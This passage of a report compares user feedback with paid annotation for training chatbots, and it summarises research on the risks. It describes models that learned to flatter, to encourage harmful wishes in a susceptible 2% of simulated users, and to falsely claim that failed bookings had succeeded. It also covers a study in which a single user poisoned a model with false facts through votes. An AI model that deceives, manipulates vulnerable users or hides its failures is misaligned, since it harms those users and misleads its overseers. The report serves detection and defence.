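|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Low stakes | +12.5 | +7.8 | +1.0 |
| High stakes | +2.9 | +16.3 | +1.8 |

Overall, real users rewarded agreement no more than crowdworkers did, but they rewarded it much more when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter and when the stakes were high, which is where agreement can do the most damage. The datasets contain different requests and answers, so differences between the voters may not explain the whole gap. Visitors to Chatbot Arena come to compare chatbots, so they might vote differently from someone who has asked ChatGPT whether to leave a spouse.

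Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking preference data separately for each kind of claim and reweighting it where it rewards inappropriate agreement. That seems better than discarding users' votes altogether. Replacing people with an AI judge doesn't guarantee an improvement. When the researchers trained a small model with judging instructions that stressed values such as supportiveness, its rate of inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher than with instructions that suppressed those values. They deliberately chose values likely to cause problems, so the result shows that the effect is possible, not that it is typical.

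### Manipulation aimed at a few users

A model that misbehaves only with users who reward it is much harder to detect than one that flatters nearly everyone, because somebody will eventually complain about the flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced such selectively misbehaving models in simulation. They started with Llama 3 8B, which its developers had already trained to be safe, and had other language models play users who rated its responses good or bad. They trained the model on these ratings with KTO, collected new ratings of the updated model's responses, and repeated the process.

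| Setting | What simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking travel with a faulty tool | Not hearing about the error | To claim that the booking had worked, or to cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A good experience soon after doing it | To leave out the risks |
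| Politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

At first, every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour. The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% did. The model learned to encourage those users' harmful wishes while giving the other 98% proper advice. Each conversation included background on the user, and for the 2% it implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model still targeted these users when the background didn't describe them as gullible.

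Suppose 70% of ordinary users approve of their answers, and training raises approval among the susceptible 2% of users from 30% to 90%. Overall approval rises from 69.2% to 70.4%, so the new model would look like an improvement in an A/B test. A reviewer who read 200 random conversations would see about four harmful ones.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety data into the training. Even at up to 75% of the data, this did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on public safety benchmarks, which would have falsely reassured a developer who relied on them. The benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the problem anyway. With 2% of users susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original.

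The second remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. The researchers tried a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and using the rejected answers as bad examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of travelling, which was harder for the judge to recognise and would be harder for users too.

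No real people took part in the experiments, and the researchers concede that one of the settings was unrealistic. The experiments show that a model can learn through training to exploit a small group of users if they reward harm and the model can recognise them, but not how many real users fit that description. Real feedback would also contain more ordinary requests, which might dilute the effect.

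*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) repeated three of the settings with 11 models of up to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were susceptible. Larger models exploited susceptible users less in the therapy setting (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship), but more in the advice (+0.81) and politics (+0.72) settings.

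The researchers changed one feature at a time to find what caused the difference between therapy and advice. Larger models became more cautious when the instructions cast them as a therapist, but they were better at detecting a validation-seeking tone and using it. Two models without safety training did as much harm in the therapy setting as the smallest chat models, so safety training, not size alone, had made the larger ones less harmful.

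These results make it risky to approve a model for one use just because it was safe in another. Most of the safety benchmarks didn't predict which models would become harmful, and neither did the models' behaviour before training. The test is recent, but the models it used date from 2023 and 2024, and nobody has shown whether the pattern holds for today's much larger models.

Personal information can increase agreement even without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. Developers who use personas to keep one user's tastes from affecting the answers others get should therefore test the model with the persona included.

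### Deliberate abuse of votes

Some people rate answers to change the model, perhaps to spread a falsehood, promote something or weaken a safety rule. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that one user with access only to the chat and the rating buttons could plant lasting false claims in a model. Training on such a user's feedback made small open models repeat invented facts and false financial news, and produce insecure code. The effects reached other users' conversations and occurred with both the KTO and DPO training methods. General benchmark scores hardly changed, so a routine check before release would probably miss the problem.

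A few hundred malicious interactions were enough, but the training sets were small. In the test with invented facts, a tenth of the 2,000 training examples were malicious. One person could hardly supply a tenth of a large company's feedback. A larger training set may not offer much protection, though, because Hillel and colleagues cite evidence that the number of malicious examples matters more than their share.

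Developers should limit how much any account can contribute, but an attacker can open several accounts, so developers should also look for bursts of similar ratings on one narrow subject. These bursts may also come from many honest users who have found the same error, so someone should read the conversations before discarding the ratings. An answer that makes an unfamiliar factual claim should pass an independent check before it becomes a positive example, however many people liked it.

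### Checklist

A developer should set limits for these measurements before training and name someone who can stop a release, because it is tempting to explain away a warning when approval is high. Several of the checks need a comparison model trained without the approval reward.

| Failure | Warning sign | Measurement | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery and false agreement | Testers find the tone wrong although users approve | Ask the same questions with and without a mistaken opinion from the user; report results by topic and stakes | Block the release; reweight the data and reward justified correction |
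| A weakened main reward | Approval rises while helpfulness or accuracy falls | Each reward's share of the total weight; a comparison model with the same dilution but no approval reward | Restore the main reward's share or set a minimum score for it |
| Habits that merely accompany approval, such as "bye" | A phrase or closing remark spreads | Frequency of common phrases before and after training | Give the approval reward only to answers that are helpful enough |
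| Escape from scoring, as with broken tool calls | Errors, refusals or questions become more common | The rate of every outcome that earns no reward or penalty | Score those outcomes and train again |
| Exploiting susceptible users | Averages look normal but the worst conversations get worse | The same request with different cues about the user; a review of highly rated conversations on risky subjects | Discard the trained version and change the reward; don't rely on a filter alone |
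| Hiding failures | Users approve of tasks that the logs show as failed | Compare the model's claims with its tool records | Base the reward on the records |
| Praise for improper answers | Proper refusals become rarer | Test both improper requests and harmless ones that resemble them | Correct the labels and keep a separate safety reward |
| Dependence on the chatbot | A few people's use grows sharply | Surveys of wellbeing, with heavy users reported separately | Stop rewarding return visits; involve clinicians |
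| Abuse of votes | Similar ratings cluster on one claim or a few accounts | Check facts before and after training; retrain without the suspect ratings | Quarantine the ratings, limit each account and restore a clean version |
| Gaming the safety scorer | Its scores improve but complaints don't fall | Re-score a sample with people and with a model that played no part in training | Replace the scorer and repeat the evaluation |

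## User feedback compared with paid annotation

OpenAI's testers sensed that something was wrong with the April 2025 update while users were giving it thumbs-up ratings. Paid annotators can look for problems that users don't notice or don't mind, but they judge answers to questions that other people asked. The table compares user feedback and paid annotation in their usual forms.

| | Users | Paid annotators |
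|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Anyone who chooses to react | People the company has selected |
| Instructions | Only the label on a button | Written guidelines, often with training |
| Prompts | Their own, whose purpose they know | Usually other people's |
| What they judge | Usually one answer | Usually two or more answers to one prompt |
| Incentive | A better answer, or a wish to help | Pay |
| Cost | Almost nothing per reaction, but filtering is expensive | Wages for every judgement |
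| Delay | Hours, but only once users have the model | Days or weeks, but possible before release |
| Checking the judge | Patterns across many votes | Test questions, repeats and second opinions |

### How OpenAI ran annotation for InstructGPT

InstructGPT is a useful historical example of paid annotation because Ouyang and colleagues described the work in detail. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, choosing those who did well on a screening test that covered sensitive prompts and agreement with the researchers. It trained them, gave them detailed instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine answers. Ranking nine answers produces 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 preference pairs, which is much quicker than collecting 36 separate comparisons, but the pairs overlap and so contain less information than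 36 independent comparisons would.

The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, from the same suppliers but without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so the screening didn't obviously make people more consistent. If every disagreement were a mistake and everyone made mistakes equally often, a contractor would be right about 84% of the time, since 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73. But some disagreements are differences of taste, which an agreement rate can't distinguish from mistakes.

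Collecting several judgements per comparison improves annotation but costs more. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, using the most common choice of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. This triples the number of judgements, and InstructGPT used only one contractor's judgement for most comparisons to save money. Discussion seems to help more. In the summary project, researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, but on about 95% of those they had discussed.

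Guidelines make annotators' judgements more uniform, partly by replacing the annotators' preferences with the company's. OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. It also told them to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, which Ouyang and colleagues suspect is partly why InstructGPT hedged so much, even on simple questions.

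### Costs and ways to check the judges

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) paid 1,500 people £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, and collected 68,371 rated answers in a month. Wages therefore came to about £15,750, or 23p per rated answer, before recruitment fees and the researchers' own time. Specialist annotators cost far more. Users' reactions are nearly free and arrive faster (Cursor can retrain its coding agent on them every five hours), but a company has to expose people to a model before they can react to it.

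Paid annotation also lets researchers check the quality of judgements directly. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people which of two answers they would prefer to receive. The researchers discarded 151 of 972 judgements because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same answer in only 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer "much" better and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly" better, so the researchers tested their models only on the clearer preferences. The sample is small, but it suggests that some disagreement between annotators occurs because individuals are inconsistent in their own judgements.

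Companies can't easily do this with users, who write their own prompts and have no reason to repeat a vote. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose an indirect check for products that sometimes display two answers and ask for a choice. One answer comes from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one. Careful users should prefer the stronger model's answers more often, while careless users should pick each about half the time:

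P(user picks the stronger model's answer) = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

Here μ is how often a fully careful judge would pick the stronger model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If μ is 0.7, a user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time has an η of 0.5. The developer estimates each user's η from their voting history and trains only on votes from attentive users.

The method needs many votes from each user. If careful users pick the stronger model 70% of the time (μ = 0.7), a developer who keeps only users who picked it at least 12 times in 20 would still keep about 25% of those who vote at random and discard about 11% of the careful ones. The developer also has to know μ in advance, because a 60% rate fits both a careful user comparing two similar models (η = 1, μ = 0.6) and a careless one comparing very different models (η = 0.2, μ = 1). Cai and Li suggest having engineers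 or language experts label a few tens of comparisons to estimate μ, so the method still relies on some expert annotation. A careful user with unusual tastes who prefers the weaker model would also look careless.

### Annotators, AI judges and automatic checks in 2025 and 2026

Companies now mix these sources. Meta combined users' heart reactions with rewards based on annotators' judgements, OpenAI used an automatic sycophancy score to train GPT-5, and Cursor used software tests to reward its coding agent on some synthetic tasks. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* describes explicit human annotation as the gold standard for capturing people's values, but also as expensive and limited by disagreement among annotators. AI judges are cheaper to scale, but their ratings can drift away from what people want.

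Automatic checks have the least noise, but they work only where a program can establish success, so they can't be used to assess the quality of a condolence letter. A test of the faulty database command from the start of this report could run it on a copy of the database and count the remaining accounts, which would catch the error even if the user and the annotator both missed it.

For questions like that, developers increasingly use AI judges, and some evidence suggests that their judgments match those of annotators well. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) paid annotators $12 an hour to decide which of two dialogues a user would find more satisfying. Two annotators judged each of 175 pairs and agreed 47.4% of the time. Two AI judges, Gemma 4 and GPT-5-mini, agreed with the annotators 59.0% of the time on average. The annotators often called ties, which the AI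 judges rarely did. When ties were excluded, the annotators agreed with each other 65.1% of the time and with the AI judges 76.3% of the time. If the annotators' disagreements were all independent mistakes, even a perfect judge would agree with them only about 77% of the time, so the AI judges were close to the maximum.

However, these annotators were guessing what a user would like, so an AI judge can agree with them and still be wrong about the user. When ChatGPT users themselves marked the answers that had dissatisfied them, GPT-5.1 identified their reactions only modestly better than chance. AI judges may also share each other's mistakes, so agreement among them does not establish that they are accurate. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) studied judgements made from a particular user's point of view. In one of its comparisons, people agreed with each other 58.0% of the time and with AI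 judges 58.9% of the time, while the AI judges agreed with each other 91.7% of the time.

A developer can reduce the risk by testing the judge first. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-Max scored 8,930 emotional-support responses on nine dimensions. Neither model had written the responses it scored. The researchers then compared the scores with ratings from clinically trained annotators. This is a sensible use of the annotators' time, since they check the judge and the judge does most of the scoring.

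### Why pairs are safer than scattered votes

Votes on single answers have a problem that more votes won't fix. As Han and colleagues found with hearts, an answer's chance of a reaction depends partly on its topic. Here is an invented example with two styles of answer:

| Setting | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|
| Companion chats | 90 hearts in 9,000 answers (1.0%) | 12 hearts in 1,000 answers (1.2%) |
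| Coding | 1 heart in 1,000 answers (0.1%) | 18 hearts in 9,000 answers (0.2%) |
| Total | 91 hearts in 10,000 answers (0.91%) | 30 hearts in 10,000 answers (0.30%) |

Style B has the higher rate of hearts in both settings, but style A has three times as many hearts overall because most of its answers were in companion chats, where people give hearts freely, while most of B's were in coding, where they hardly ever do. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. If each style had supplied half its answers in each setting, B's overall rate would have been 0.70% and A's 0.55%. A developer who trained on the pooled votes would teach the model the style that did worse in both settings.

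Paired judgements avoid this because both answers respond to the same prompt. Suppose an answer's appeal is the sum of two parts:

r(x, y) = t(x) + q(x, y)

where t(x) is how generous people are with that kind of prompt and q(x, y) is what the answer itself contributes. For answers A and B to the same prompt, the difference in scores that a Bradley-Terry model learns from is q(x, A) − q(x, B), and t(x) drops out.

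A developer with only single votes could compare the styles within each topic, which would reveal B's lead here. But users' generosity also depends on their mood and on whether the conversation is ending, and the logs may not show either. An A/B test also works, because random assignment gives both styles a similar mix of topics and moods.

Even in pairwise comparisons, if model A is better for companionship and model B for coding, the overall winner depends on how many prompts of each kind the developer includes, so results should be reported by topic.

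### Do annotators represent users?

Han and colleagues argue that paid annotators don't represent users. Annotators follow a company's guidelines, whereas users have their own goals and values, and this difference matters more as the audience grows. OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the preferences of four-fifths of the contractors and tested them on the rest. Accuracy was only slightly lower for the held-out contractors (69.6%) than for those used in training (72.4%). The models had therefore learned more than a few individuals' quirks, but the test didn't measure how well they would predict the preferences of people unlike the contractors.

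PRISM offers better evidence on that question. Its 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries and included samples designed to match the populations of Britain and the United States. Participants chose their own topics, although the researchers steered many of them towards discussing values or controversial subjects. Each opening prompt went to up to four of 21 models, and participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without guidelines on what makes an answer good.

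The ranking of models depended heavily on who was voting. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among participants in the United States, one Llama model was seven places lower in Asia, and a Mistral model was seven places higher in Africa. Results from random samples of 100 people were so noisy that almost any of the ten best models could rank first. InstructGPT's 40 contractors each made far more judgements, but that doesn't make up for there being so few of them.

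Kirk and colleagues then simulated choosing one model for everybody. A model chosen by 100 American men tended to suit the whole American sample less well than one chosen by 100 people from the full sample. A model chosen by 100 white Americans was slightly better on average for the whole population, but worse for people who weren't white. Even the most popular model would be a participant's favourite among four only 45% of the time, which is short of a majority but above the 25% expected by chance.

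This is evidence against relying on small, uniform groups of annotators, but it doesn't show that users' clicks are more representative. PRISM's participants were paid, and the researchers could balance them by country and gender, which nobody does for the users who press thumbs-up. If heavy users or enthusiasts rate more often, a company may have millions of ratings and still get a skewed result.

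Choosing the right people isn't enough if all the answers they see are alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday prompts, participants chose among four answers, some of them selected to express opposing values. For example, a reply to a grieving person might appeal to faith or stay secular. Preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 leading models answered in English, nearly all gave answers that reflected secular values and self-expression, and the range of their answers covered only 41% of people's preferences.

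When the researchers sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, 60–80% of the sets contained no answer expressing traditional values, or none expressing an emphasis on security. People who wanted such an answer could not vote for it. Asking a model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and the share with a security-minded one from 30% to 53%. Zhang and colleagues used this method to collect the 233,319 comparisons in the Community Alignment dataset. The 41% figure comes from prompts where values could plausibly matter, so it is weak evidence about requests to fix code. But users, like annotators, can vote only for the answers they are shown.

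### What users can't verify

Cai and Li call users the best experts on answers to their own questions, which is true of some questions. Someone who asks a model to write an invitation, for example, knows what it is for and whether it sounds like them. InstructGPT's contractors couldn't see where an answer would appear, and *From Feelings to Metrics* reports that outsiders struggled with prompts tailored to one person, because they had to keep track of that person's constraints and might have different tastes.

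People often ask a chatbot questions because they don't know the answers. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together can judge whether the reply is clear and kind, but probably not whether it is correct. A thumbs-up then mostly measures the reply's confidence and tone. Similarly, a reply offering emotional support can feel comforting and still be bad for the person, which is why *What Users Cannot See* involved clinicians. Kirk and colleagues raise a similar doubt about their own data because people may prefer chatbots that act human despite evidence that this can harm them.

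Paid annotators can also approve wrong answers unless they have the knowledge and time to check them, and even then they may share users' preference for agreement. OpenAI generally told its contractors to skip questions they lacked the expertise to judge, which avoids unreliable labels but leaves the hardest questions unlabeled. Paid annotation in medicine or law therefore calls for doctors and lawyers. If a developer can't afford many, it makes sense to reserve them for answers that users liked and that would do harm if wrong.

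### LMArena and other public comparisons

LMArena, which began as Chatbot Arena, is a public website where visitors write a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. This combines some advantages of user feedback and paid annotation. Voters write their own prompts, each vote compares two answers directly, and hiding the models' names reduces the influence of brand loyalty. The site uses the votes to rank models, and developers can train on them.

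The main criticism of user votes is that they may reflect a narrow range of people and prompts. Kirk and colleagues describe Chatbot Arena's users as a narrow community whose prompts lean towards coding and other tasks. When they applied PRISM's ranking method to Chatbot Arena's votes, OpenAI's GPT models ranked much higher than they did in PRISM, and some small open models ranked lower. Neither ranking is the correct one. PRISM favoured controversial subjects, and its models were instructed to keep answers to about 50 words, which may have hidden some of the stronger models' advantages.

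Presentation also affects votes. In PRISM, longer answers, numbered lists and a closing question raised ratings, and refusals lowered them, although these features together explained only about 6% of the variation. Chatbot Arena's voters favor answers that wrongly agree with them, so a model trained to win their votes could rise in the rankings by flattering them.

Rankings are also vulnerable to selective reporting. Suppose a company enters ten equally good versions of a model, and chance moves each version's score by about five points. The highest of the ten scores will on average be nearly eight points above that version's true level. If the company publishes only that score, it will seem to have made progress when it has made none. Collecting new votes on the chosen version would remove most of the error.

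### Project Lily: paid reviewers of real conversations

Companies can also pay people to judge users' conversations. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, a 404 Media investigation based on leaked documents, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT conversations, then rate and criticise the chatbot's replies. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

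According to Patel's (2026) summary of the investigation, *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'*, reviewers check whether the reply answers the prompt and look for sycophancy, condescension, emojis and stock AI phrasing. ChatGPT may say that it found information, but it mustn't claim personal experience, for example by speaking "as a chef". Reviewers reportedly earn more than $50 an hour. If a conversation takes ten minutes to read and rate, each review costs over $8, compared with 23p for a rated answer in PRISM.

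This arrangement uses real prompts, unlike many that annotators write for the job, and lets a reviewer mark down flattery that the user enjoyed. It doesn't solve verification, because reviewers flag only obvious factual mistakes. Patel suggests that other teams check accuracy. One reviewer said that the guidelines keep changing and often conflict. A model trained on labels from different months could learn from contradictory standards, so a developer should store the guideline version with every label and re-judge a sample after each change.

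The biggest drawback is the loss of privacy for users. According to The Next Web's *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (2026), reviewers don't see usernames, but they can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the person, which sometimes includes roughly where they live. The summary probably helps reviewers judge what the user wanted, but it also makes the user easier to recognise. OpenAI first runs a filter to remove personal information, but acknowledges that the filter can miss some.

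Consent is disputed as well. A person who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably don't imagine a contractor reading them. 404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users about human readers, and the company pointed to a help page only after the article was published. Anthropic says it reviews chats only from users who have opted in, and Google displays a notice in Gemini that people review some saved chats. The Next Web argues that a 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice requires companies to inform people when collecting their data, even if the contractors can't identify anyone. A developer planning human review should put the notice where users will see it before they type.

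### Which source suits which purpose

| Purpose | Best source | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Finding failures nobody predicted | Users' complaints and corrections | Have someone read them before training |
| Learning whether an answer was useful in practice | What users keep, undo or come back to fix | Check against a satisfaction survey |
| Adapting to one person's tastes | That person's own choices and edits | Keep them out of the default behaviour |
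| Setting a default style for everyone | Paired judgements from a broad, balanced sample | Offer answers that really differ |
| Checking code, calculations or tool use | Automatic tests | Look for ways to pass without doing the task |
| Judging medical, legal or other specialist answers | Qualified annotators | Measure how often they agree, and discuss the hard cases |
| Teaching proper refusals | Trained annotators with a written policy | Include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones |
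| Detecting flattery | Paid reviewers told to look for it | Don't let user approval overrule them |
| Scoring millions of answers | AI judges | Compare them regularly with people, including the users concerned |
| Comparing versions before release | Annotators and AI judges on a fixed set of prompts | Report results by topic |
| Comparing versions after release | A/B tests of users' behaviour | Add an independent check of accuracy and harm |
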